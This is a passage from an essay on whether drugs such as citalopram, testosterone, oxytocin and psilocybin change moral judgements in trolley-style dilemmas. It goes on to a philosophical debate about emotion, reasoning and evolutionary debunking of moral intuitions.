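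The average percentages hide a problem. The table gives the share of dilemmas in which people in the smaller trial accepted harm, based on their answers about themselves.

| Type of dilemma | Larger trial: placebo | Larger trial: lorazepam | Smaller trial: placebo | Smaller trial: lorazepam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal, such as the switch case | 64% | 48% | 44% | 61% |
| Personal, victim would otherwise live | 23% | 28% | 23% | 28% |
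| Personal, victim would die anyway | 49% | 59% | 52% | 56% |

Acceptance of harm in personal dilemmas rose in both trials, although the rise in the smaller trial is not statistically significant when each type of dilemma is analysed separately. In impersonal dilemmas, acceptance fell by 16 percentage points in one trial and rose by 17 in the other. Neither change is significant, and with only five such dilemmas per session, both may be noise. But a drug that made people attend more to the number of lives at stake should have raised acceptance in impersonal dilemmas in both trials. The results fit better with a drug that makes people mind violence a little less.

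*Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (Martinez, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger crossover trial of the same dose, in which 81 people took lorazepam and placebo at least two weeks apart. They filled in a questionnaire about how much injustice bothers them, rated how blameworthy or praiseworthy people in short animations were, and took a test of how quickly they associated moral actions with pleasant words. Lorazepam had no significant effect on any of the three.

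None of the three tests involved sacrificing one person for several, so the trial doesn't contradict the earlier results. It does suggest that lorazepam has little effect on people's moral outlook in general, whatever it does to their answers about the footbridge. The researchers also report that people who scored highest on placebo tended to drop the most on lorazepam, and take this to mean that the drug's effect depends on a person's score without it. A simpler explanation is that people who score unusually high on one day usually score closer to average on another, with or without a drug, because no test measures them perfectly. The researchers themselves say that scores on the association test agree only moderately from one occasion to the next.

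### Testosterone

Several studies had found that people with naturally high testosterone give more utilitarian answers. Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues considered three possible explanations, which Gawronski and Ng describe. Testosterone might make people focus on rewards and outcomes, which would raise their sensitivity to consequences. It might make them worry less about punishment, which would lower their sensitivity to norms. Or it might make them readier to act. Any of the three would lead to more "push" answers.

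In *Exogenous testosterone increases sensitivity to moral norms in moral dilemma judgements*, Brannon, Carr and colleagues (2019) gave 100 people 14 mg of testosterone in a nasal spray and another 100 a placebo. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, people who took testosterone were less likely than the placebo group to accept harmful acts that did more good than harm, by 0.37 standard deviations. In the CNI model analysis, they were also more sensitive to norms, by 0.46 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ reliably in sensitivity to consequences or preference for inaction.

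Among the same volunteers, those with naturally high testosterone were less sensitive to norms, whereas the dose seemed to have the opposite effect. UT Austin's *Testosterone has a Complicated Relationship with Moral Reasoning, Study Finds* reports the researchers' explanation that certain personalities go with certain hormone levels. For example, people with strong psychopathic traits tend to have more testosterone and care less about norms, but the testosterone needn't be the cause.

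Even the link between natural testosterone and moral judgement is uncertain. *Testosterone and cortisol do not predict rejecting harm* (2021) used process dissociation and found that natural testosterone predicted neither concern about harm nor concern about outcomes.

Other trials of testosterone are much smaller. Freitas and Osório (2022), in *Moral judgment and hormones*, reviewed 20 studies of hormones and moral judgement, including two crossover trials in which 20 women each took 0.5 mg of testosterone under the tongue. In one, testosterone made no overall difference. Only women with longer index fingers relative to their ring fingers, which researchers take as a rough sign of low testosterone exposure before birth, gave more utilitarian answers, and only in personal dilemmas where the victim would die anyway. In the other, utilitarian answers rose only in personal dilemmas where the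 victim would otherwise have lived.

Arnocky, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Exogenous Testosterone on Men's Moral Decision-Making*, gave 30 male students 150 mg of testosterone, and Freitas and Osório report that it did not change their utilitarian answers on average. If testosterone had a real effect on answers to one of these kinds of dilemma, we would expect both trials to find it. Researchers who test several kinds of dilemma and also divide people by finger length will often find a significant result somewhere by chance.

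Freitas and Osório still see a tendency for testosterone to be associated with utilitarian judgement. I would give more weight to Brannon and colleagues' result, because their trial was by far the largest of the four and Freitas and Osório scored its methods at 79% on a quality checklist, against an average of 38% for the randomised trials they reviewed. But it is one trial with a surprising result, so someone needs to repeat it.

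### Oxytocin and people's own group

Kudlek's worry about altruism that favours people close to us is easiest to test with oxytocin, which Persson and Savulescu had hoped might make people more generous. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo and divided them into small groups. Each man could keep some money, put it in a pool that helped his own group, or put it in one that also hurt a rival group. Oxytocin made the men give more to their own group, but it did not make them keener to hurt rivals for gain. It did make them more aggressive towards rivals who threatened their group.

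In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu and colleagues asked Dutch men whether they would sacrifice one person, who had either a typical Dutch name or a foreign one, to save several others. On placebo the name made little difference. On oxytocin the men were less willing to sacrifice the Dutchman than the foreigner. The researchers concluded that oxytocin mainly makes people favour their own group and, to a lesser extent, think worse of other groups.

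If these results hold up, they come close to what Kudlek fears, because the name of the man on the track should not matter to a utilitarian. Parochial altruism takes two forms, generosity limited to one's own group and hostility to outsiders, and the evidence is better for the first.

Oxytocin research has a poor replication record, though. The best-known early finding was that oxytocin makes people trust strangers with their money. Declerck and colleagues (2020), in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, repeated that experiment with several hundred people and found no overall effect. A Belgian laboratory that had published positive findings later combined them with its unpublished oxytocin experiments and found practically no effect overall. No one seems to have tried to replicate the in-group findings on Declerck's scale, so it would be rash to treat them as either established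 or refuted.

Oxytocin's effects on ordinary dilemmas are equally unclear. Freitas and Osório describe a trial in which 24 units of oxytocin did not change how often men gave utilitarian answers, although it reduced activity in brain regions that are active when people feel torn. In a larger trial, of 74 men and 60 women, it made men more willing and women less willing to accept personal harm that would benefit themselves. The two effects were similar in size, so a study that pooled men and women might have found no effect.

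### Psilocybin and empathy

Some philosophers think drugs that adjust a single feeling are the wrong approach, because more empathy or less aggression is an improvement only in some situations. Brian Earp has suggested psychedelics instead. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) sets out Earp's three requirements. The treatment must be biomedical, it must not work by turning particular feelings up or down, and it must make someone better across many situations without simply being a cognitive enhancer. Psychedelics might qualify because they loosen habitual ways of thinking. Streicher and colleagues also mention that the drugs can make people more suggestible, which an unscrupulous guide could exploit.

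Thomas Pokorny and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making*, tested psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, at 0.215 mg per kilogram of body weight. In 32 people it increased emotional empathy, which is how strongly people feel with someone else, but not their ability to recognise what others feel. It did not change the answers of the 24 who also judged moral dilemmas.

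People with more empathic concern are usually less willing to accept the sacrifice, so we might have expected fewer utilitarian answers. But that relationship is modest, and 24 people are too few to rule out an effect of that size. People can also almost always tell when they have taken psilocybin, so they may report more empathy because they expect to feel it. The result is useful for Kudlek's argument because a drug can apparently raise one moral feeling a good deal without changing people's dilemma answers much.

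### What happens over weeks and years

Persson and Savulescu want lasting changes in people's dispositions, but giving someone a single dose in a laboratory provides little evidence about those. The effects of one dose can differ greatly from those of longer use. The antidepressant citalopram, for example, raises serotonin activity within hours, but patients usually take it for weeks before their mood improves.

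There are a few longer experiments. Siegel and Crockett cite one in which people who took citalopram for two weeks behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by cheating the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Siegel and Crockett point out that we can't tell whether those people cared more about the other player or just expected that player to cooperate.

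In *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, Moutoussis, Barnby and colleagues (2024) gave 74 people either 20 mg of citalopram a day or a placebo for a week. The volunteers watched several partners split small sums of pretend money, some mostly fairly and some mostly unfairly, and rated how much each partner meant to harm them. The researchers had predicted that citalopram would make people think better of their partners. It didn't improve first impressions, but it helped people refine their view of each partner as they saw more splits. This is roughly the reverse of what we should expect from a drug that strengthened snap judgements. The blinding was poor, because 25 of the 42 people on citalopram noticed effects and guessed correctly what they were taking.

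*Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* reports another trial, in which healthy people took a related antidepressant over a longer period. The drug affected how they responded to rewards and punishments, which matters for Greene's revised account of how people come to feel bad about pushing. But the trial did not test moral judgement.

Genetic studies are another way to look at lifelong differences. *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Marsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2011) compared 65 people with different versions of a gene for the protein that reabsorbs serotonin. People with two short copies reabsorb less of it, much as people on citalopram do. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave killing someone as a side effect of saving five people an average rating of 4.29, against 4.98 for people with two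 long copies. The groups did not differ when the death was the means of saving the five.

Citalopram did the reverse, changing answers about the footbridge but not the switch. Perhaps having more serotonin available from birth affects people differently from having more for an afternoon. Or perhaps the gene makes no difference, since only 13 people had two short copies and many results from small studies of single genes have turned out to be false. Either way, we couldn't predict the effects of a genetic enhancement from the effects of a pill.

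### Do any of these drugs make people deliberate less?

Propranolol is the best candidate for a drug that shifts moral judgement towards intuition. People on placebo took about 7.5 seconds to judge personal dilemmas and 6.4 seconds to judge impersonal ones, while people on propranolol took about 6.5 seconds for both. The propranolol group also gave fewer ratings in the middle of the scale (29%, compared with 41% on placebo). Terbeck and colleagues suggest that the drug made people deliberate less and trust their immediate responses more.

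But they also suggest that a stronger aversion to harm could have caused both changes, which seems at least as likely. It takes longer to choose between two flats you like equally than between one you like and one with a damp ceiling, even if you think just as carefully. So when people mind killing more, they should decide faster even if they haven't become less thoughtful.

In the shock experiments, neither citalopram nor levodopa changed how long people took to decide overall. Levodopa did reduce the extra time people take when someone else will receive the shocks, and people who slow down more for others also tend to be more hyperaltruistic. This could mean that people on levodopa deliberated less about strangers, but Crockett and colleagues offer other explanations, such as that the drug made people less uncertain about what strangers feel. Citalopram, if anything, made people more cautious,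 since they sped up less when one option was clearly better.

In the one relevant study of oxytocin, *Oxytocin promotes intuitive rather than deliberated cooperation with the in-group*, Ten Velden, Daughters and De Dreu (2017) reported that the hormone increased cooperation when people relied on intuition but not when they deliberated. This would mean that oxytocin changes people's intuitions rather than making them rely on intuition more, and that someone on oxytocin could cancel the effect by stopping to think.

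We know most about testosterone. An influential 2017 paper reported that testosterone made men do worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, but later studies contradicted this. The rival teams then designed a trial together. They gave 1,000 men either testosterone or a placebo, followed by a version of the test with seven reworded questions (Knight, Nave and colleagues 2025, *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?*). *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn't make men overconfident* (Dolan 2026) reports that the dose was 11 mg and that men on testosterone averaged 3.01 correct answers, against 2.86 for men on placebo.

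The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the 2017 result. The confidence interval also limits how large a harmful effect could be. At its lower end, the testosterone group would average about 2.7 correct answers instead of 2.86, so the dose is unlikely to have made men much less reflective. It did make them less confident in their answers, which we would not expect if they had started to trust their intuitions.

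Brannon and colleagues used a similar dose and found that people became more sensitive to moral norms. Together, the two trials seem to show that testosterone changes people's answers to dilemmas without making them reflect less. The comparison is imperfect, because Brannon's volunteers included women, and arithmetic puzzles may not measure how much people reflect on killing. Still, it is the closest thing to a direct test, and it suggests that a drug can make someone less utilitarian in the laboratory by changing what they care about.

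No drug is known to shift people from deliberation to intuition in moral judgement. The shock experiment suggests that citalopram makes people care more about causing pain. We don't really know what explains the reported effects of propranolol and lorazepam, and those effects may not be real.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether citalopram affects moral intuition, deliberation or both by using Bago and De Neys's method, which asks people for a quick answer and then a considered one. Volunteers would do this on citalopram and on placebo. If the drug strengthened their intuitions, their quick answers would change. If it also made them deliberate less, they would revise those answers less often when they had time to think.

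## Is it a moral loss if feeling gains influence over judgement?

The bioethicists John Harris and Sarah Chan thought the first citalopram experiment, from 2010, had found the kind of drug Kudlek worries about. They wrote that if serotonin affects moral behaviour, it does so for the worse, by putting moral judgement under the control of emotion. Crockett and colleagues replied that this defined moral judgement too narrowly. If emotion is part of how people judge, a drug can change their feelings about harm without damaging their judgement.

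In *Moral enhancement and pro-social behaviour*, Chan and Harris (2011) call serotonin a possible "moral de-enhancer" that bypasses reasoning. They argue that a moral agent cares about doing the right thing, so she needs to check whether what seems right to her is right. To do that, she has to ask which principles she accepts and whether her reaction fits them. Consulting the same feeling again wouldn't check it, they argue, just as buying more copies of a newspaper, in Wittgenstein's example, wouldn't confirm the news in the first.

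Like Persson and Savulescu, they think that moral feelings developed for life in small communities and suit the modern world badly. But they draw the opposite lesson. A drug that strengthens our aversion to hurting whoever is in front of us, they argue, could make it harder to accept local sacrifices for the sake of global development.

Chan and Harris are right that people should check their feelings, but the experiment did not show that citalopram stops them from doing so. It recorded people's answers, and Chan and Harris inferred from the fall in utilitarian answers that people were reasoning worse. That inference works only if good reasoning leads people to push the stranger. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who looked for reasons gave more weight to norms, so a less utilitarian answer may come from more reasoning.

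Chan and Harris make a similar inference from the ultimatum game, taking the volunteers' greater tolerance of unfair offers as a sign that emotion had undermined a concern for fairness. But the volunteers still recognised which offers were unfair, and someone who accepts such an offer because some money is better than none may be reasoning well.

The dispute with Crockett is partly about what a moral judgement is. May (2018) argues in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that there is no compelling evidence that mere feelings are necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. This would count against Crockett's reply if the reply meant that feeling alone can amount to moral judgement. But May also thinks that emotions can help people reason by drawing their attention to relevant information, which doesn't fit Chan and Harris's view of emotion and reasoning as opposing mechanisms. A volunteer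 whom citalopram made more upset about the stranger's death might simply have thought about it more.

### Turning the objection round

Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, reply that Harris and Chan's complaints, even if correct, support changing people's brains in the opposite direction from citalopram. They do not claim that citalopram improves anybody.

Kahane and Savulescu first point out that the experiment covered only dilemmas in which someone must kill or seriously harm one person to save several. They think it highly unlikely that more serotonin makes people less utilitarian across the board. The shock experiment that Crockett and colleagues published two years later fits this view, since people on citalopram gave up money to spare a stranger pain. Kahane and Savulescu add that the drug's effect conflicts only with a simple act utilitarianism on which people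 should calculate in every case.

Calling citalopram a de-enhancer also assumes that utilitarianism is true. A deontologist who believes that pushing the stranger is wrong would say that the volunteers judged better on the drug, and no experiment can settle that disagreement.

But suppose utilitarianism is true and fewer utilitarian answers are a change for the worse. Then we have a reason not to raise serotonin, and apparently also a reason to lower it. Researchers can already do this by depriving people of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. When Kahane and Savulescu wrote, nobody had tested how this affects answers to dilemmas, but they expected it to make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

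Kahane and Savulescu add that most people are already highly deontological and citalopram only makes them more so, so they think anyone who regrets the drug's effect should also regret where people started. This is the shakiest part of the argument, because answers in the 42-country survey were more mixed than it suggests. But they don't really need the claim. If utilitarian answers are better, there is room for improvement as long as many people reject the sacrifice.

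Kahane and Savulescu treat the complaint about emotion separately, because some emotions may favour utilitarian answers. If emotion does corrupt moral judgement, everyone's judgement is already corrupt, with or without citalopram. Someone who wanted people to judge by pure reason would have to support radical biomedical change to weaken the influence of feeling.

### Is the present level the best one?

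Harris could respond that serotonin levels are best left as they are. Kahane and Savulescu reply that he would then have to show that the present level is best, which they find highly implausible. Evolution favours reproduction rather than good moral judgement, and our ancestors lived in very different conditions, without police or aeroplanes.

There isn't really a single present level of serotonin either. It varies with genes and over the course of a day, and millions of people take antidepressants that affect it. Diet matters too. Cultivated chickpeas contain more tryptophan than wild ones, and some researchers think farmers in the ancient Middle East selected them for their effects. If so, people have been unknowingly altering their serotonin for thousands of years.

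Kahane and Savulescu, building on work by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, diagnose status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they happen to be. If someone thinks that more of a trait would be bad, we should ask whether less of it would be good. If they say no, we should ask for some reason to think that people have ended up at exactly the right point. Sometimes there is such a reason, as with the size of the human heart, which evolution may well have got about right.

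This is a good reply to anyone who treats the natural level as sacred. But we can be sure that a level is wrong without knowing which way to move it. Suppose the best level of some trait is equally likely to be 45 or 55, people are now at 50, and the damage equals the square of the distance from the best level. Staying at 50 certainly does 25 units of damage. Moving to 55 does either no damage or 100 units, which is 50 on average, and the same is true of moving to 45. It therefore makes sense to stay at 50, although 50 is certainly not the best level.

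So people can oppose raising or lowering serotonin without believing that the present level is ideal, because they may not know enough to support a change. Kahane and Savulescu suspect that status quo bias often comes from this kind of modesty. They answer that some values are beyond reasonable dispute, for example that extreme and persistent selfishness is a vice. This answer helps with uncertainty about values, but not with uncertainty about what a drug would do to people over several years. Better evidence about those effects could justify a change in either direction.

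### The passenger on Flight 253

In December 2009, passenger Jasper Schuringa overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253. Chan and Harris suggest that a serotonin-induced aversion to harming people might have paralysed him, with disastrous results for everyone else on board. They offer the case as a rare real-life version of the trolley problem.

They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Schuringa was defending himself as well as the other passengers, he was presumably afraid, and the man he attacked was the source of the danger, whereas the man on the footbridge is innocent. Kahane and Savulescu add that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were frightened, not because they thought it would be wrong to tackle a terrorist. A drug that makes people reluctant to kill an innocent man in a story may not make them less willing to tackle an attacker.

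Nobody knows how much serotonin Schuringa had, or whether citalopram would have affected him, since in the 2010 experiment it mainly changed the answers of people with a lot of empathy. Even if the drug would have kept him in his seat, we could learn very little about its overall effects from one bad outcome, just as the fact that seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars doesn't show that seat belts do more harm than good.

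Kahane and Savulescu argue that this case could also support the opposite conclusion. If Schuringa acted because he had less serotonin than the others, they suggest, perhaps we should lower serotonin in the general population, or at least make sure that somebody like him is on every plane. They are right to accept the premise only for the sake of argument, because the case supports their side no better. As they point out, low serotonin might also explain why the terrorist acted as he did. A population with less serotonin might contain more rescuers and more attackers, and we have no idea in what proportion.

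Schuringa's case is also weak evidence for favouring reasoning over feeling. Chan and Harris concede that he may have acted largely on emotion and that the outcome was "fortuitously" the better one. If so, a strong feeling led him to do the right thing when he had little time to think.

### Does the reversal answer the complaint about reasons?

Kahane and Savulescu's reversal responds well to the complaint that citalopram moves people in the wrong direction, but less well to Harris and Chan's other objection, which is about how the drug moves people.

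Suppose Maria thinks it would be wrong to push the stranger. She takes something that lowers her serotonin, and by the afternoon she thinks she should push him. She hasn't learned anything new about the case or noticed a mistake in her earlier thinking. If people should change their moral views only for reasons, Maria's change is just as bad as the opposite change on citalopram, and recommending one drug in place of the other doesn't avoid the problem.

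Kahane and Savulescu could reply that Maria's opinion on Sunday didn't come from reasons alone either, since it depended partly on her genes and on what she had been eating. That is true, so refusing the drug wouldn't leave her with a purely reasoned view. But one more influence of this kind could still do harm. A judge whose sentences already vary with his mood shouldn't start deciding them by tossing a coin. A drug would be easier to defend if it cancelled out an influence that Maria herself wanted to get rid of.

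Harris and Chan may instead be worried about whether Maria can still check her feelings against her principles after taking a drug. Here the reversal does work, because if strong feelings make checking harder, a drug that weakens her horror at pushing should make it easier.

Strong feelings make it harder for people to act on their judgement, but how much harder is an empirical question. Carter (2017), in *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement*, quotes Harris's warning that people may not be free to do what their intellect tells them is right if their aversions are "too strong to be routinely overridden". Carter replies that we don't regard naturally very sympathetic people as worse at moral reasoning. The shock experiment suggests that citalopram, at least, doesn't come close to producing an aversion that strong. People on the drug demanded more money to shock the stranger, but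 they still agreed to do it, whereas someone with an irresistible aversion to causing pain would have refused any amount.

### Sympathy as a response to reasons

Harris had criticised drugs that act on emotion in general, not just citalopram, and he developed the criticism in *How to Be Good* (2016). He argues that ethical judgements can't be felt, because no sense organ could feel them. According to Persson and Savulescu, he describes the enhancement of attitudes like sympathy as "designed to bypass reasoning". He also thinks such enhancement is unnecessary. If he felt little sympathy for the global poor, he might need help with feeling it, but he wouldn't regard the lack as a moral problem. He would only need to know what was right and that he ought to do it.

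Persson and Savulescu think Harris's position sounds like Socrates' view that anyone who knows what is good will do it. Harris accepts that people sometimes fail to do what they think they should, but says they need to stiffen their sinews. Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only mean stronger motivation, which is what they want drugs to provide. They agree with Harris that sympathy is often misdirected, so they think people need sound judgement as well as enough feeling to act on it.

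This reply is strong in cases of weak will, because a drug that helps someone act on a conclusion she has already reached doesn't bypass her reasoning.

Persson and Savulescu win part of the argument by definition when they insist that enhanced sympathy must respond to reasons. We would still have to find out which drugs enhance sympathy in this sense. Citalopram is a difficult case because it seems to make people respond more to one kind of reason, the pain or death they would cause directly, and so perhaps give less weight to others, such as the lives of five people on a trolley track.

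They draw a similar line around the God Machine, an imaginary computer from one of their earlier papers. It monitors everybody's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit a murder or another terrible crime, which would clearly bypass that person's reasoning. In *Enharrisment*, a short reply to Harris, they say that such a machine is not a moral enhancement as they understand it, though it might still be justified because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being. Harris says in *Moral Blindness* (2016) that the large question in their debate is what makes something a moral enhancement. Some of their disagreement therefore seems to be about a word, and whether it would be good to use a particular drug doesn't depend on what we call it.

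The word "moral" still matters if it makes a drug sound better than it is. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects that if every drug that improves people's feelings and behaviour makes them more moral, then alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can do so too. A man who becomes generous after three drinks may do some good that evening, but few of us would say he had become a better person. Persson and Savulescu could answer that drink clouds his judgement and that his generosity won't last.

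### Choosing to change a feeling

Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, defends using drugs that act on emotions directly, without first improving a person's beliefs or reasoning. His example is James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that his emotional reactions still lead him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and a drug would reduce this bias.

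Harris thinks that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. Douglas cites psychological research in which people's automatic racial bias did not correlate with their belief in stereotypes. If so, James could give up every false belief about race and still be biased. Even when a false belief causes a feeling, we can sometimes treat the feeling directly. Therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by gradually exposing the patient to spider-like things, without correcting the patient's beliefs about how poisonous spiders are.

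Douglas also points out that people already change their feelings without improving their reasoning. A man who keeps cheating on his partners might stop going to the bar where he usually does it. He avoids the temptation and learns nothing, yet hardly anyone would object. Even Kant, the philosopher most associated with basing morality on reason, came to give similar advice. According to Carter, he recommended visiting places where poor people lack basic necessities in order to cultivate sympathy.

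In a stranger example, a man wants to feel more for the global poor, so he sets his television to show images of poverty too briefly for him to notice them. Douglas admits that some people will find this troubling, but doubts that it is wrong. The images bypass the man's reasoning while he watches, but he reasoned about whether to use them. Even though he chose the treatment for a good reason, he could later lose some of his ability to reason about whom to help, for example if he started giving to whichever charity matched the images without comparing it with others.

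Verkiel does not accept this defence, agreeing with Harris that moral decisions have an intellectual side which such drugs fail to address, and concludes that Douglas is defending something amoral, neither moral nor immoral. That seems a fair description of the effect on James's emotions alone, but it is harder to accept for everything James does, since he recognises an injustice in his own conduct and takes steps to end it.

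A person's reasons for changing a feeling can also be terrible. Douglas mentions Heinrich Himmler, who thought that morality required murdering the Jews and therefore suppressing sympathy for them. Himmler would have considered a drug that dulled this sympathy a moral improvement. Harris and Chan want reasoning to check feeling, but Himmler's sympathy might have restrained his monstrous reasoning.

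Douglas takes the risk of such misuse seriously. Doctors performed lobotomies with too little regard for how the brain works, and scientists once proposed electrical brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots. But he thinks that this history, like Harris's arguments, shows only that changing emotions directly is sometimes wrong. To show that it usually makes people morally worse, someone would have to study the whole record of such changes, including those made by ordinary methods such as rewarding children for sharing.

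### Patients who never chose

James has thought about his bias and decided to reduce it, but people who take antidepressants usually just want relief from depression. If the pills also change how they feel about harming others, nobody has weighed up that change. Harris's objection about bypassing reasoning is most convincing in such cases.

In *Disease, Normality and Current Pharmacological Moral Modification*, Levy, Douglas and colleagues respond to Crockett's call for caution. One of her points was that a drug may only restore a depressed patient's serotonin to normal. Levy and colleagues agree that caution is needed but think the effect of a single dose is still some evidence about longer use. They also argue that we can't assume healthy people's moral dispositions are ideal. It isn't clear, for example, when someone ought to reject an unfair offer.

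They agree with another commentator that for many drugs the best response may be to tell people about these effects. A manager who knows that her tablets may make her more reluctant to hurt people can take that into account when deciding whether to dismiss an incompetent surgeon. She may still feel awful about it, but she can ask whether the surgeon's patients would be safer.

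## Can moral intuitions be trusted?

A manager who feels awful about dismissing an incompetent surgeon may just be squeamish. Or she may have sensed something she can't yet put into words, for example that the surgeon makes mistakes because the hospital gives him too many patients. A drug that strengthens such feelings will make her judgement worse if they are mostly squeamishness, but could make it better if they are usually responses to something real.

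Suppose a person faces 100 yes-or-no moral questions. Her intuition is right on 70, her reasoning is right on 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38 questions, and reasoning will be right on 24 of those. If she follows her reasoning whenever they disagree, she gets 80 right. A drug that made her always follow her intuition instead would lower her score to 70, even though her intuitions would be no worse. If her intuition were right on 90, the same drug would raise her score from 80 to 90.

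People disagree about which moral judgements are correct, so philosophers who doubt moral intuitions usually ask where they came from. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of the process that produced it. Suppose a man believes that it is 20 degrees outside because his thermometer reads 20, and then finds out that the needle stuck last year. It may still be 20 degrees, but he no longer has any reason to think so. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene think that many people who believe it is wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge are in a similar position.

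### Feelings that evolved in small groups

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or a stone.
2. They therefore evolved quick emotional reactions to violence of this kind. They evolved no such reaction to killing someone by hitting a switch, which has been possible for only a century or two.
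3. This explains why pushing the stranger seems worse than diverting the trolley.
4. It makes no moral difference how long ago a way of killing became possible.
5. So people's reactions give us no reason to think that pushing is worse.

Singer accepts that brain scans can't prove any moral view without a moral claim such as step 4. Greene, whose work Singer relied on, has become less sure of step 2, which is an empirical claim. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), he writes that he is increasingly convinced that people mostly learn their aversion to pushing. He doesn't think this does much to justify the aversion, since people can learn bad habits too.

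Singer applies the same reasoning to much of commonsense morality. Like Persson and Savulescu, he explains people's partiality to their relatives by shared genes and traces the idea of desert to the exchange of favours. A monkey that accepts grooming without returning it is likely to be attacked, and creatures with language may come to call such cheating wrong.

If Singer is right, people would have sympathy and a sense of justice whether or not these feelings led them to the right answers. So we couldn't assume that strengthening these feelings would be better.

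Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* adds an explanation of why the feelings seem so reasonable. Greene imagines Alice, who goes on many dates and explains whom she liked by saying that one man was witty and another self-absorbed. Her friend notices that she has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. The friend can suspect Alice of rationalising without refuting anything she said about wit. Greene thinks many deontologists are like Alice, because their complicated theories of rights and duties so often forbid what already feels horrible.

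His other main example is punishment. Anger at cheats probably evolved because punishing them kept groups cooperating. That anger was imprecise, so people also want to punish when it will do no good. Someone who insists that the sick, harmless prisoner must finish his sentence may think she has seen that he deserves it. On Greene's account, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given her a desire for retribution and retribution were also right.

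### Does the argument also debunk utilitarianism?

Guy Kahane objects that arguments like these also threaten Singer's own utilitarianism. Utilitarians believe that suffering is bad. Animals that minded their own pain and that of their young left more descendants than animals that didn't, so evolution explains this belief at least as well as it explains the horror of pushing. Kahane also notes Greene's speculation that utilitarian judgements originate in immediate emotional responses to harm to others. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a moral belief, it also discredits the utilitarian's reason for saving the five.

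Greene asks whether he should feel uneasy about loving his own children more than others if he does so only because they share his genes, and whether someone who rejected every such feeling would be rejecting their own humanity. He leaves these questions open. He thinks consequentialist principles aren't true but are the best available standard for public decisions.

Singer thinks we can trust at least one moral belief, that five deaths are worse than one. It doesn't seem to him to come from evolution, because natural selection gave people no general love of humankind. He compares it to an axiom of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, which says that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Singer calls the belief a rational intuition and thinks the alternative to accepting it is moral scepticism.

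In 2012 Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek developed this reply, arguing that an intuition is most trustworthy if it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if no evolutionary or similar process explains why people would hold it even if it were false. They thought that impartial benevolence passes this test and that special concern for oneself or one's family fails. The ability to reason evolved because it helped our ancestors with tasks such as finding food, but it can also lead people to truths that are no use for survival, as it has in advanced mathematics.

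Kahane answered in 2014 that this doesn't rescue utilitarianism. The axiom requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good. For that, utilitarians need the belief that suffering is bad, which has an obvious evolutionary explanation. If they keep this belief, they can't reject special concern for one's own children just because it evolved.

That is a serious problem for Singer. He could say that anyone who has had a toothache knows that pain is bad without needing to trust evolution. But then he would be relying on what seems obvious from personal experience, and many parents would say that their duty to their children seems obvious in the same way. The argument from evolution therefore gives us reason to be less confident in moral intuitions generally, but little reason to trust utilitarian ones more than the rest.

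Singer has also relied on intuitions about particular cases. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) points out that his argument for giving to famine relief starts from the claim that a man walking past a drowning child ought to save the child, even if it muddies his suit. A child drowning in front of us is the sort of emergency our ancestors would have met.

### Pushing a man and dropping him

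A better debunking argument asks what sets off an intuition, rather than where it came from. Greene's version concerns personal force, which a bystander uses when his own muscles move the victim, whether he pushes with his hands or with a pole. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People think it worse to kill one person to save several if the killing involves personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference in itself.
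3. If something that makes no moral difference influences a judgement, we should trust that judgement less.
4. So we should trust people's judgements about the footbridge less.

The second premise is fairly easy to accept. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene jokes that if a friend called from beside the trolley tracks for moral advice, you probably wouldn't ask whether he had to push the man or could use a switch. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people who notice that force has influenced their judgment often reject it as morally irrelevant, and one participant felt "fooled".

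Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested the first premise with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they divided into Eastern, Southern and Western groups. Some participants read that a bystander could stop the trolley by pushing a man in front of it, and others read that he could use a switch to drop the man onto the track. Everyone rated the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). They also judged a similar story about a speedboat and people drowning. The table shows how many points lower the average rating was when the killing involved personal force.

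| Countries | Trolley story | Speedboat story |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 |

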